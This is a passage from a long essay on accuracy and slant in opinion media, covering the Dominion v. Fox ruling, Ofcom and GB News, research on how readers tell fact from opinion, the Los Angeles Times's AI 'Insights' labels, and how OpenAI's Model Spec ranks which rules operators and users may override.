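These messages don't show that everyone at Fox was lying. Dobbs testified that he still believed the election had been stolen, and Bartiromo testified that she still could not say what had happened. Dominion's lawyers picked the messages that helped their case, and Fox accused them of cherry-picking. But Bartiromo had very little basis for her belief. Before her interview with Powell, the only email Powell had sent her was written by an anonymous author who said that Dominion machines flipped votes. The author also claimed to have visions and to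 have been "internally decapitated".

### The pressure to keep viewers

Fox had angered its audience on election night by being the first network to call Arizona for Biden. By 15 November its average prime-time audience had fallen 35 percent, from 5.35 million to 3.46 million. (Davis wrote 37 percent, which doesn't match his own figures.) The prime-time audience of Newsmax, a smaller channel that Trump was promoting, rose from 129,000 to 412,000, according to Dominion's complaint.

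Fox executives repeatedly discussed the risk of losing viewers. On 9 November Suzanne Scott, the chief executive of Fox News, wrote to Rupert Murdoch, who chaired the parent company, that viewers needed to know "we aren't abandoning them". An executive who tracked the brand reported that viewers' opinion of Fox had fallen to the lowest level the company had ever seen. When a Fox reporter fact-checked a Trump tweet about Dominion, Carlson asked Hannity to get her fired and complained that the stock price was down. A producer told Bartiromo that the audience did not want to hear about a peaceful transition.

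Fox replied that ratings did not drive its revenue, most of which came from television providers regardless of audience size. It also pointed to testimony that audiences normally shrink after an election. The figures partly support this. Newsmax gained 283,000 prime-time viewers while Fox lost nearly 1.9 million, so even if all of Newsmax's new viewers had come from Fox, they would explain only about 15 percent of Fox's loss.

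But executives can act on a fear that turns out to be exaggerated, and their messages leave little doubt that they were afraid. The timing suggests that the fear mattered more later. Powell first accused Dominion on Bartiromo's show only a day after Fox had declared Biden the winner, when most of the bad ratings were still to come. A credulous host and a sensational guest are enough to explain that broadcast, but executives let the story run for weeks after their own researchers had called it false, probably because they wanted to keep viewers.

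Murdoch called Giuliani's press conference of 19 November "[r]eally crazy stuff". Dominion's lawyers later asked him whether he could have told Scott or the hosts to stop putting Giuliani on the air, and he said that he could have but hadn't.

### Why the opinion defence failed

Fox also argued that its hosts had been giving opinions. It relied on the two cases that Carlson and Rachel Maddow had won, in which judges decided that viewers would take an accusation on a talk show as exaggeration.

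Davis separated fact from opinion under New York law by asking whether the words had a precise meaning, whether they could be proved true or false, and what the context and wider setting would suggest to a viewer. The claim that an algorithm flipped votes was provable either way. The context didn't help Fox either, because the hosts had presented themselves as seeking the truth and kept talking about evidence. Bartiromo asked Powell what the evidence was, and Davis thought a reasonable viewer would conclude that there was some.

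The judge in Dominion's defamation suit against Fox classed every statement as either fact or "mixed opinion", an opinion that implies the speaker knows damaging facts the audience has not heard. Rachel Maddow had escaped liability in an earlier case partly because she gave viewers the facts behind her exaggeration. Sidney Powell and Rudy Giuliani, by contrast, kept promising evidence, and Fox admitted that it never received the proof Powell said she had.

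The hosts' own testimony made it harder for Fox to argue that viewers shouldn't have taken their statements as fact. Bartiromo said that she reported the news, and Dobbs said that people watched him for accurate information. Davis also found it "oxymoronic" for Fox to call the statements opinions while claiming legal protection for them as accurate reports of newsworthy allegations.

### What actual malice requires

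Dominion still had to prove "actual malice", which means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is true. McDougal had failed to show this in her case against Fox. A publisher is reckless if it had serious doubts about the statement or was highly aware that it was probably false. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that someone responsible for the publication had this state of mind, so general scepticism within the company isn't enough.

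Failing to investigate doesn't by itself prove actual malice, even if a sensible person would have investigated, though deliberately avoiding the truth can count as evidence of it. So a host who never doubts a guest is in some ways safer than one who checks a claim, comes to doubt it and broadcasts it anyway. Dobbs's apparent sincerity would have helped him at trial. Sincerity doesn't help British editors in the same way before IPSO, which can find a paper in breach for carelessness.

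Davis left a jury to decide actual malice, damages, and whether the parent company had taken part in publishing the statements. Fox settled for $787.5 million on the eve of the trial in April 2023, according to Michigan Public (2025), which describes the sum as probably a record for an American media lawsuit. Fox admitted no error, but it acknowledged the court's finding that "certain claims about Dominion" were false. Michigan Public overstates the ruling when it says the judge had found that Fox defamed Dominion, because he had not decided whether anyone at Fox knew or suspected that the claims were false.

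Most plaintiffs never obtain evidence like the messages that Dominion had, so the size of its settlement can give a misleading impression of how severely American law punishes false broadcasting. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a $3.8 billion suit by Trump's social media company against the Washington Post for lack of evidence of actual malice. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Loses $3.8B Defamation Battle With Blunt Ruling*, the Post had by then corrected its article, which wrongly said that the company had paid a $240,000 loan fee. Three months later a former Dominion executive lost a case over *The Deep Rig*, a film about the 2020 election that the businessman Patrick Byrne had financed. Johnson (2026) reports in *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart* that this suit also failed on actual malice.

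When Smartmatic sued Newsmax, the network argued, much as Fox had, that it had only reported serious allegations by Trump and his supporters. ABC News' *Smartmatic's suit against Newsmax over 2020 election reporting appears headed for trial* reports that Davis, who was also hearing that case, ruled partly for each side in September 2024 and left several key issues to a jury. Newsmax settled with Smartmatic for $40 million before the trial began, and in August 2025 it agreed to pay Dominion $67 million.

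Smartmatic's $2.7 billion suit against Fox has lasted much longer. In January 2025, a New York appeals court allowed it to continue but dismissed some claims against the parent company, according to Michigan Public's *Fox News headed for trial, again, over 2020 election fraud claims* (2025). That December, both sides asked the judge to decide important points without a trial, and Smartmatic's lawyer said there was no real dispute that Fox had been reckless about the truth.

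By then federal prosecutors had also brought criminal charges against Smartmatic, which said Trump's Justice Department was pursuing it out of revenge. Fox says the charges matter because Smartmatic may have been losing business for reasons unrelated to Fox's broadcasts (Mediaite, *Court Grants Fox News Additional Discovery in Smartmatic Case*). On 7 May 2026 the appeals court gave Fox more time to gather evidence on this (Washington Examiner, *Fox News granted additional discovery in Smartmatic voting machine case*, 2026). More than five years after the broadcasts, the companies were still preparing for a trial.

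### Falsehoods that name nobody

A defamation claim must also be "of and concerning" the person who brings it. Fox didn't contest this, since each of the twenty statements mentioned Dominion by name. Fox's hosts and guests made other claims that week that didn't name a company. On 5 November Bartiromo posted allegations on social media about "dumps" of votes for Biden. The next day, on Dobbs's show, Powell described a supposed secret CIA program for changing votes, which a federal agency had debunked. She had not yet connected the program with Dominion. Neither her claim nor Bartiromo's was among the statements in the lawsuit.

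If every guest had said that unnamed people stole the election, Dominion would have had no case, and viewers would have been left with much the same false belief. Viewers can't sue for being misled. Davis cited a poll in which 61 percent of Republicans still thought Biden had not won fairly, though he added that nobody could attribute this directly to Fox.

False reassurance about a disease doesn't defame anyone either. In their 2020 paper *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues studied Fox's two biggest opinion programmes, Carlson's and Hannity's, in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February 2020. Hannity played down the danger at first and began to change his tone late that month. The economists had people code the transcripts to confirm this difference, then asked Fox viewers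 in a survey when they had started taking precautions. Hannity's viewers had started later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's earlier.

The economists then compared American counties. Those where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more Covid cases and deaths early in the pandemic. But these counties might differ in other ways, so the economists also used the time of sunset. People tend to turn on the television around nightfall, and the two programmes aired an hour apart, so sunset affects which one a county watches more, for reasons unrelated to its politics or health. With this method, the economists again found that more viewing of Hannity was linked to more cases and deaths. The gap in cases began to close in mid-March, after Hannity changed his tone.

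Few people could get a Covid test in those weeks, so the study's case counts are unreliable. County data can't show what individual viewers did, and the sunset method works only if nightfall affects health in no other way. The study also measured how seriously each host took the virus, which includes predictions and emphasis as well as false statements.

The comparison between Carlson and Hannity is still useful because their programmes were on the same partisan channel and appealed to similar people. Carlson gave a conservative audience an unwelcome warning and it kept watching him, so the audience alone can't explain what Hannity said. That same autumn, Carlson wanted a colleague fired for fact-checking a tweet.

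### The British rules

British broadcasting law protects the audience directly, so nobody has to show that a false statement damaged a named person. Ofcom, the communications regulator, licenses television and radio stations and enforces a code. The code requires broadcasters to report news "with due accuracy" and present it "with due impartiality" (Olsson, 2026, *Government’s choice for Ofcom chair raises concerns over GB News impartiality*). "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme, so a station doesn't have to give every view equal time. Another rule bars factual programmes of any kind from materially misleading audiences.

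These rules should make a British Fox News difficult to run. GB News has tested them since it went on air in June 2021. Its output leans strongly towards Reform UK and the right of the Conservative Party, as The Week's *The rise of GB News* describes. Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, presents a show three nights a week. A typical evening programme opens with the presenter's own views. A panel then discusses the news, often with a single liberal guest whom the others shout down.

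In March 2024 Ofcom found that GB News had broken its broadcasting code in two editions of a show presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. According to Ofcom's *Politicians as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters* (2025), the channel had failed to present the news impartially because a politician had read it. Ofcom did not accuse him of reading out anything false.

GB News challenged two Ofcom decisions in the High Court, and in *GB News -v- Ofcom* (2025) Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed both. She held that a programme can't be a news programme and a current affairs programme at the same time, and that Rule 5.3, the ban on politicians as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters, applied only to news programmes. Ofcom then withdrew three more decisions, about programmes that the Conservative MPs Esther McVey and Philip Davies had presented in 2023. It also dropped six investigations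 into GB News, Talk TV and LBC (Maher, 2025, *Ofcom drops politician presenter investigations against GB News*). Ofcom removed all five decisions from GB News's compliance record (Ofcom, 2025).

Ofcom proposed extending the ban to news in any type of programme. Broadcasters objected that this would in practice stop politicians from presenting anything, and in October 2025 Ofcom left the rule as it was. It changed its guidance instead, according to *Politicians presenting the news*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. When an MP presents the news within another kind of programme, Ofcom will now consider the MP's status and any position the MP has taken on the story when it judges whether the item was impartial. A politician may present a news programme only in circumstances that the broadcaster could not have foreseen or controlled. The guidance also requires broadcasters to make a presenter's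 political allegiance clear, which in effect labels the presenter.

All five withdrawn decisions concerned impartiality, so the Rees-Mogg case is not evidence about whether a partisan channel gets its facts right. The £100,000 fine that Ofcom imposed in October 2024 over *People's Forum: The Prime Minister* also concerned impartiality, and GB News challenged it too, according to City AM's *GB News wins legal review of Ofcom's breach of impartiality ruling*.

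The channel's critics have also mostly studied its balance. *GB News seems to have become Reform TV* (Rusbridger, 2026) describes how its author, a former editor of the Guardian, had 20 journalists watch 15 hours of the channel's prime-time programmes. They reported many glaring breaches of impartiality. Rusbridger is a critic of the channel, and the breaches don't show that its programmes were inaccurate, since a programme can be completely one-sided without saying anything false.

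Some disputed broadcasts involve claims of fact. In June 2026 a guest on GB News said that gay men were more likely to abuse their adopted children and that the statistics had proved this "time and time again". The claim named nobody, so the men it described would have struggled to sue, but viewers could complain to Ofcom. Sugg reports in *Ofcom opens two investigations into GB News over alleged homophobic rhetoric* that about 3,000 did and that Ofcom opened an investigation. Campaigners complained mainly of homophobia, so Ofcom can investigate such a broadcast without deciding whether the statistics exist.

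The argument about GB News has since moved further from accuracy. Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that he would encourage two of the channel's critics to set up "a left-wing version of GB News". Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, calls the reply remarkable and argues that the regulator misunderstands the law. Like Jeff Bezos in defending his opinion pages, Cheshire counts on other outlets to supply the missing views. A rival channel might give viewers the other side of an argument, but it wouldn't correct a false statistic for people who never watch it. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reports that ministers said the same month that they were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters.

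### When the facts held

Outlets that aren't partisan also broadcast falsehoods. Before the 2024 US election, the BBC, which is supposed to be impartial, joined two comments from different parts of a Trump speech so that he seemed to endorse violence. It later apologised, and its director general and head of news resigned. In November 2026 a Florida judge allowed Trump's defamation suit to proceed, according to TheWrap's *BBC Fails to Get Trump’s $10 Billion Defamation Lawsuit Dismissed*. The judge thought the editing alone might make actual malice plausible, but was deciding only whether the case could continue.

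A partisan host can also be accurate, as Maddow was about the article she used to attack One America News. But one segment doesn't establish her general record. Court cases can't establish any host's record either, because people sue over the worst broadcasts and ignore the accurate ones.

The best counter-example comes from Fox itself. On election night, its decision desk, the team that projects election results, called Arizona for Biden even though Trump's supporters did not want to hear it. Trump's adviser Jason Miller accused Fox of trying to invalidate their votes, and the Republican Party's spokeswoman demanded a retraction, but Fox did not retract the call. Biden did win the state, by about 10,500 votes, a margin so thin that another network could reasonably have waited.

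Other parts of Fox sometimes resisted the claims of election fraud. Executives cancelled Pirro's show on 7 November because they feared she would spread conspiracy theories. On 12 November the channel broadcast a segment concluding that no legal challenge so far seemed likely to change the result in any state, and Trump began urging its viewers to switch to other networks. In December an executive told Bartiromo that she could no longer book Powell or Giuliani.

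Fox thus upheld some facts but not others for the same audience. A specialist team made the Arizona call as a single decision. On the opinion shows, hosts chose their guests, and executives who doubted those guests disagreed about whether they could overrule a host. On 5 January 2021, Murdoch relayed a suggestion that the three prime-time hosts should tell viewers that Biden had won. Scott wrote to a colleague that the hosts were "all there" privately, but that Fox had to be careful about annoying the viewers.

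## What readers make of labels and one-sided facts

Newspapers that separate news from opinion rely on two assumptions about their readers. The first is that readers can tell when they are reading opinion and will be on their guard, as Dibblee thought they were with the editorials of a paper they distrusted. The second is that a columnist who gets her facts right can't mislead readers very badly, however hard she argues for one side. Researchers have found that readers recognise opinion less reliably than editors would like, but their findings cast more doubt on the second assumption.

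### Sorting sentences

In February and March 2018 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,035 adults to sort short political statements into factual statements and opinions. Pew's report, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018), counted a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and as an opinion if it rested on the speaker's values and beliefs. Respondents were scored on five factual statements, all true, such as "President Barack Obama was born in the United States", and five opinions, such as "Abortion should be legal in most cases". The survey also included two borderline statements, which were not scored.

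Only 26 percent of people got all five factual statements right, and 35 percent got all five opinions right. The researchers seem too gloomy in describing the overall result as only a little better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get at least three out of five right half the time, and all five about 3 percent of the time. Among Pew's respondents, 72 percent got at least three of the factual statements right, and 78 percent got at least three of the opinions right. But 28 percent misjudged most of the factual statements, which would be a large share of a newspaper's readers.

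In March 2019 the polling company YouGov put the same ten statements and two new ones to 2,500 Americans. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, report that 45.7 percent got six or fewer of the twelve right, a score no better than chance. If everyone had guessed at random, about 61 percent would have scored that low, so respondents as a group did better than guessing, though not by a wide margin.

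Some people in this survey seem to have guessed. Others kept classing statements that suited their own party as facts and those that suited the other party as opinions. Better-educated and better-informed people guessed less, but their mistakes were about as partisan as everyone else's. Pew had found the same bias in its survey, where 37 percent of Democrats but only 17 percent of Republicans classed as factual the statement that a $15 federal minimum wage was "essential for the health of the U.S. economy". The statement that Obama was born in the United States was correctly classed as factual by 89 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans.

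Part of that gap probably arises because people use the question to express what they think of the statement, as Graham and Yair suspected in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*. They tested this with 10,614 respondents in four online experiments, two in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022. Some respondents said whether they agreed with each statement or thought it accurate before they said whether it was fact or opinion.

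After people had expressed their views, the gap between political opponents shrank, clearly so in three of the four experiments. Graham and Yair estimate that answers given out of loyalty to one's side inflate the gap by 50 to 60 percent in the United States, so an honest difference of ten points would be measured as fifteen or sixteen. But people's accuracy did not improve. Some stopped giving answers they knew were wrong, while others stopped giving correct answers they had chosen only out of loyalty.

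The scores also depend on how the researchers classified the sentences, some of which were hard to classify. Pew counted the minimum-wage statement as an opinion. "Essential" is a judgement, but economists try to measure what minimum wages do, and the editor of the bus column would have asked for evidence. Mettler and Mondak concede that one of the "facts", that the militant group ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, is borderline. Some people who failed these tests may have noticed, as a careful editor would, that a sentence mixed fact and opinion.

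People had the most trouble classifying the statement that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. Only 26 percent recognised this false claim as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. Some may have been reluctant to call something so untrue a "fact".

If Mettler and Mondak are right, the accuracy rule has a problem, because these readers would treat a falsehood in a column as a difference of opinion rather than an error to correct. Pew's results also suggest this, since people who wrongly classed a true factual statement as an opinion mostly disagreed with it. Senator Lindsey Graham did something similar when he told his interviewer that they each had an opinion.

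### What readers know about the page

Newspaper readers see a sentence along with the name of the paper, the heading on the page and perhaps the columnist's photograph. These may give them information that the sentence alone does not.

Naming the outlet doesn't seem to help readers classify statements much. Pew showed its respondents a second set of eight statements, most of them attributed to the New York Times, Fox News or USA Today, and found that the names had almost no effect. The one small exception was that Republicans correctly classified factual statements attributed to Fox 77 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Democrats.

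Labels help only readers who know what they mean. In spring 2018 the Media Insight Project, a joint venture of two American research organisations, surveyed 2,019 adults for *Americans and the News Media* (2020). Half had little or no familiarity with the term "op-ed", according to the American Press Institute's *Confusion about what's news and what's opinion is a big problem*. More than a quarter were unfamiliar with the difference between an editorial and a news story, and about as many were unfamiliar with the difference between a reporter and a columnist.

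The survey also found that 43 percent were unfamiliar with "attribution", though a reader can notice the words "experts say" without knowing the term. Reporters use attribution to show that a claim isn't their own, and columnists such as Lydia Polgreen can leave it out. Readers who don't notice attribution in a news story therefore won't notice when a column lacks it.

Three quarters of respondents said it was easy to tell opinion from reporting in the outlet they used most, but only 47 percent said so of national newspapers and 43 percent of social media. They were judging their own skill, so their actual performance could be worse. The American Press Institute also reports that 42 percent believed most of the reporting they saw was commentary posing as news. Dibblee worried that readers trusted the news columns too much, but many in this audience had stopped trusting them at all.

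Many publications did little to help readers tell news from opinion. In 2017 students at the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, examined 25 local newspapers and 24 national news and opinion sites. Only 20 of the 49 labelled any articles by type, according to Wang's *How can news organizations help readers tell the difference* (2017). Nearly all of those 20 labelled only their opinion columns (Poynter, 2017). The count is nine years old, and papers may have improved since.

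A newspaper's label can also disappear when somebody shares the article. The American Press Institute points out that all links on Facebook look the same. The doctoral dissertation *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online* discusses the related problem that many search engines and social media sites do not mark opinion pieces as opinion.

Most people seem to miss labels on news stories. In *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) report two online experiments in which labels attracted little attention and did not change how credible readers thought a story was. In the second experiment, readers who saw a label that explained the type of story remembered it more often and were more accurate about which label the story should carry. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, describes similar findings from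 the Center for Media Engagement, possibly from the same research.

These experiments mostly measured trust, but an editor prints "Opinion" above a column so that people will read it differently, rather than trust it more. The label can't do that if nobody notices it. Some readers did notice the explanatory label, and a sentence of explanation is easy for a paper to add.

### The Los Angeles Times's AI labels

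In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times tried a much more ambitious label. Its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, announced an AI tool called Insights for the opinion articles that the paper now grouped under "Voices". According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the tool estimates where an article's views fall on the political spectrum and adds an annotated summary and "different views on the topic from a variety of sources". In principle, such a tool could tell readers both which side a columnist is on and what she has left out.

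The LA Times removed its AI tool from one article the day after the launch. In the article, the columnist Gustavo Arellano had argued that Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles, should not forget the Ku Klux Klan's role in its history. The tool generated a note, quoted in TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, that some local histories treat the Klan of the 1920s as "white Protestant culture" reacting to a changing society, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Ryan Mac, a New York Times journalist, drew attention to the note on social media, and many people took it as a defence of the Klan.

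The note's last few words, however, sound like a criticism of the local accounts, and if such accounts exist, the whole sentence may be accurate. But it appeared in a feature that offers readers other views, so it looked like a reply to Arellano on the Klan's behalf. C. P. Scott had warned that presentation, as well as omission, could distort the truth.

At about the same time, the tool rated an op-ed by Scott Jennings as centrist despite its right-leaning arguments, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Jennings had written about Donald Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. An opponent of Jennings would probably have started with Trump's threat to withhold federal aid unless the city's leaders met his demands, but the opposing view that the tool generated left it out.

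Two bad results in a day aren't enough to estimate an error rate, because critics publicised the failures and nobody counted the notes that were fine. But the Los Angeles Times tells readers that its editorial staff do not create the Insights analysis. A reader who relied on Insights to check a columnist was therefore relying on text that was edited less than the column.

Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, objects to the ratings even when they are accurate. He argues that they make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who sees a left-wing rating on a column about housing knows whose side she would be joining before she has read the argument. This is a real drawback, and Pew's results suggest it could be a large one, since people were already more likely to dismiss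 a statement as opinion when it suited the other party. But any label that tells readers where a writer stands will have some of this effect, and a newspaper that wants readers to be on their guard has no grounds to object to it.

### Two true columns about crime

A column can leave readers with a false idea of the world even if they all recognise it as opinion and every figure in it is correct.

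Two opinion columns can describe opposite trends in crime and both pass a fact-check. In a hypothetical city, the police recorded 12,000 crimes ten years ago, 7,500 the year before last and 8,400 last year. A columnist who wants more police officers writes that crime rose by 12 percent last year. Another, who would rather spend the money on youth clubs, writes that crime has fallen by 30 percent in a decade.

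Most people who read only the first column would probably guess that the city is more dangerous than it used to be, while people who read only the second wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong lately. Neither group has read a false sentence, but both are mistaken about something that matters when they decide how many police officers the city needs.

The editor could make each columnist include the other's figure, by writing that crime rose last year but is still well below its level ten years ago. That would be a better sentence, but it is harder to turn into a rule. There is usually another true figure to add, and an editor who insists on every relevant one ends up writing the column herself. If the city's population grew from 400,000 to 480,000 over the decade, the second columnist will want to say that crimes per thousand people fell from 30 to 17.5, a drop of 42 percent. The first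 columnist will want to use a different starting year if the police recorded only 9,000 crimes nine years ago, because the fall since then is just 7 percent.

Clause 1 would probably allow both columns, because it mostly does not cover omission. IPSO might step in if the wording implied something false, as it did with Forsyth's column about trade. If the first columnist added that the streets had never been more dangerous, the police figures would show that she was wrong. But she doesn't need to say so, because her readers are likely to draw that conclusion themselves. An AI assistant with fixed facts could write either column.

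*Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, a study of how a campaigning English newspaper shaped opinion over many years, cites Italian research that found populist cable news affected people's perceptions of crime rates. Those channels may have broadcast false stories as well as selective ones, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of selecting facts, as the two columnists did.

### Fox viewers who watched CNN

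The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested selective coverage more directly, by paying people to change channels. Fortune (2022) describes their sample as 763 Fox News viewers who typically watched about 14 hours of the channel a week. Before the experiment they watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, and 92 percent called themselves Republicans, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). In September 2020 the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of more than 300 to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week, while the others carried on as usual.

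Broockman and Kalla looked for what they call partisan coverage filtering, which they described in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. A channel can do this without broadcasting anything false, by giving an hour to one true story and ignoring another.

PolitiFact reports that after four weeks, the CNN group knew more about Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. They were also more aware of how a channel sets an agenda through its choice of topics, and some of their views on issues had changed. Most still liked Trump, and they had not become liberals. But they did not dismiss what they saw on CNN as fake news, which suggests that they had lacked some of this information because Fox had not covered it.

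CNN also chooses what to leave out, so an experiment that paid its regular viewers to watch Fox might well fill gaps in their knowledge too. The original experiment can't completely separate the effects of slant from those of falsehood. If watching CNN reduced misinformation about Biden, some of what the Fox viewers had believed was untrue, and a stricter accuracy rule at Fox might have helped with that part.

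### The doctor who died

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared the effects of falsehoods and misleading truths in Covid vaccine stories on Facebook in 2021. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how different stories affected their willingness to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend those estimates to 13,206 links about the vaccines, and accounted for how many people had seen each one.

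Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false deterred people more per view than unflagged stories that encouraged doubt without being false, but the unflagged stories reached a far bigger audience. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the flagged misinformation had 46 times less impact than the unflagged stories.

A less persuasive message can do more damage if it reaches more people. In a hypothetical example, a false post seen by a million people puts off four in every thousand, or 4,000 people. An accurate but alarming story seen by 50 million puts off only one in every thousand, but that amounts to 50,000 people.

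One real story reached more than 50 million Facebook users, over a fifth of the site's American audience. It was a Chicago Tribune article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", and the headline added that the Centers for Disease Control was investigating why. CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, reports that the article got more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

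A fact-checker would have no obvious reason to change that headline. It reported one death but not how often such deaths happen anyway, and its effect depends on readers not knowing that rate. Among a million American adults, several hundred will die in a typical two weeks, most of them old or ill but a few apparently healthy. When a government vaccinates tens of millions of people, some will die soon afterwards by coincidence.

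The study mostly covered news rather than opinion columns, and it measured whether people intended to get the injection, not whether they got it. The factor of 46 comes from a model that applies laboratory results to Facebook, so the exact number is uncertain. False claims may have reached so few people partly because Facebook showed posts to fewer people once fact-checkers had rated them false, so the study doesn't show that false claims are harmless. If so, fact-checking helped limit the spread of false claims but could do nothing about the Tribune's headline. The misleading stories came from mainstream news sources (MIT Sloan, 2024), which are presumably the most likely to pass a fact-check.

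### How long an op-ed lasts

Editors sometimes doubt that opinion pages change anybody's mind. If they were right, one-sided columns would not matter much. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two experiments that tested this, one with the general public and one with policy experts. According to Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*, 3,567 people took part through an online tool. Each person was randomly assigned either to read one of five op-eds or to a control group.

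Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Coppock and colleagues also express this as a shift of 10 to 20 percentage points, which is very large for a single article. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. Readers' views on subjects their op-ed did not discuss hardly changed, so they seem to have responded to its argument rather than to a general mood.

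About half of the op-eds' effect on readers' views had faded after ten days, but it changed little more by day thirty, according to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018). The researchers estimated that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes.

*Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* lists ten corrections to the study. Seven are to sentences that didn't match the article's tables, and none of the ten affects a conclusion.

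The participants were easily recruited volunteers, not a representative sample, and many would have skipped the op-ed if the study hadn't given it to them. The control group also did not read an opposing piece, so the figures measure how well one side persuades readers who see no reply. They are therefore a fair guide to how each of the columns about crime might affect someone who reads only that one. The results do not suggest that the column with the better choice of figures would be more persuasive.

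### Why corrections are hard to make stick

If a column misleads by stating something false, a newspaper can try to repair the damage with a correction. Mettler and Mondak expect correction to work at least some of the time in the simple case where one person claims that unemployment is 10.5 percent and another shows him the official figure of 3.7 percent.

Mettler and Mondak worry more about someone who looks at the official figure and replies that everybody is entitled to an opinion. He doesn't dispute the evidence, because he doesn't think evidence could settle the question. Their survey didn't test corrections, so this is an inference from how people sorted the statements, but a reasonable one given how many classed a claim about the age of the Earth as an opinion. A correction under an opinion column may be especially easy to dismiss this way, because the column is already labeled as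 opinion.

In Pew's survey, 39 percent of people with a lot of trust in national news organisations identified all five factual statements, compared with 18 percent of those with little or none. The survey doesn't show whether distrust causes the mistakes. But a newspaper that prints a correction wants to reach readers who believed the false version, and those who distrust the paper seem the least likely to recognise a factual statement.

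Corrections also come late. Those that IPSO ordered appeared months after the columns, and in the op-ed experiment much of a column's influence remained after one month. Readers who have forgotten the column may keep the opinion it gave them, and a correction on page 2 won't mean much to them.

None of this helps readers of the crime columns or the Tribune's headline, which contain nothing to correct. Those readers need the missing information. The experiment with Fox viewers comes closest to testing whether supplying it works, and it did work, at least during the month when the researchers were paying the viewers.

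### What opinion pages are for

John Oakes, who wanted the New York Times's op-ed page to make readers think, would probably have been pleased to learn that op-eds change minds. In *This column will probably change your mind*, Ekins, Coppock and Kirby (2018) present this finding as good news because it suggests that people are still "capable of considering new evidence and reaching new conclusions". On this view, a writer who persuades people with a true and clearly labelled argument has done nothing that needs correcting.

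This is largely right. Every argument selects its facts, and an editor who tried to stop that would have to decide which true things readers may know. The Tribune could have added context to its story about the doctor, but if it had kept his death quiet to protect the vaccination campaign, it would have deserved to lose its readers' trust. Democrats and Republicans also responded to the op-eds in much the same way, which is encouraging because it means columns can do more than rally people who already agree.

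But the defence depends on readers knowing that they have heard one side and being able to hear the other. Many don't notice the label, and a shared link may not show it. Someone who reads both columns about crime is better informed than someone who reads neither, so the charge of slant is weak against a page like the one Oakes wanted, which welcomed disagreement. Readers of a page that prints only one side have to look elsewhere for the other. Bezos said that the internet now supplies the other views. The Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study could have watched CNN at any time, but they hardly ever did until they were paid to.

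## What AI developers fix and what they let operators change

A campaign group that sets up its own AI assistant can choose a side, but how far it can also change the facts the assistant gives depends on the company that developed the underlying model. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (July 2025) describes settings that let users adjust ChatGPT's tone or give it standing instructions. "These controls don't change the facts", the company promised, only how ChatGPT communicates them. For example, a caregiver might want more encouragement and a teacher more sources.

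Six months earlier, OpenAI had stressed in *The power of personalized AI* (2025) that one person's customised ChatGPT might respond "very differently" from another's, and that this was "very much by design". An illustration showed some of the traits a user could pick, including "Witty", "Opinionated" and "Poetic".

The two posts are compatible, since two columnists can write differently about the same budget figure. There is no particular reason for a poetic style to make an assistant get a figure wrong. An opinionated style is riskier, because opinions such as "the minimum wage destroyed jobs" often contain factual claims.

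Both posts concern ChatGPT, where the person who changes the settings is usually the one reading the answers. OpenAI sets out its rules for operators in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. These rules allow much more than the July promise suggests.

### Five levels of authority

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) assigns each rule one of five levels, which determine whose instructions can override it. One level is called "developer", which is OpenAI's word for an operator.

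| Level of the rule | Who can override it in a conversation |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI only |
| Developer | OpenAI, or an operator who does so explicitly |
| User | OpenAI, or an operator or user who does so explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI, operators and users, even by implication |

The rule against swearing is a guideline, so a user can override it without mentioning swearing, for example by asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate. The rule against helping to build a biological weapon is a root rule, which no instruction can override. Root rules have outranked even OpenAI's own messages to the model since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

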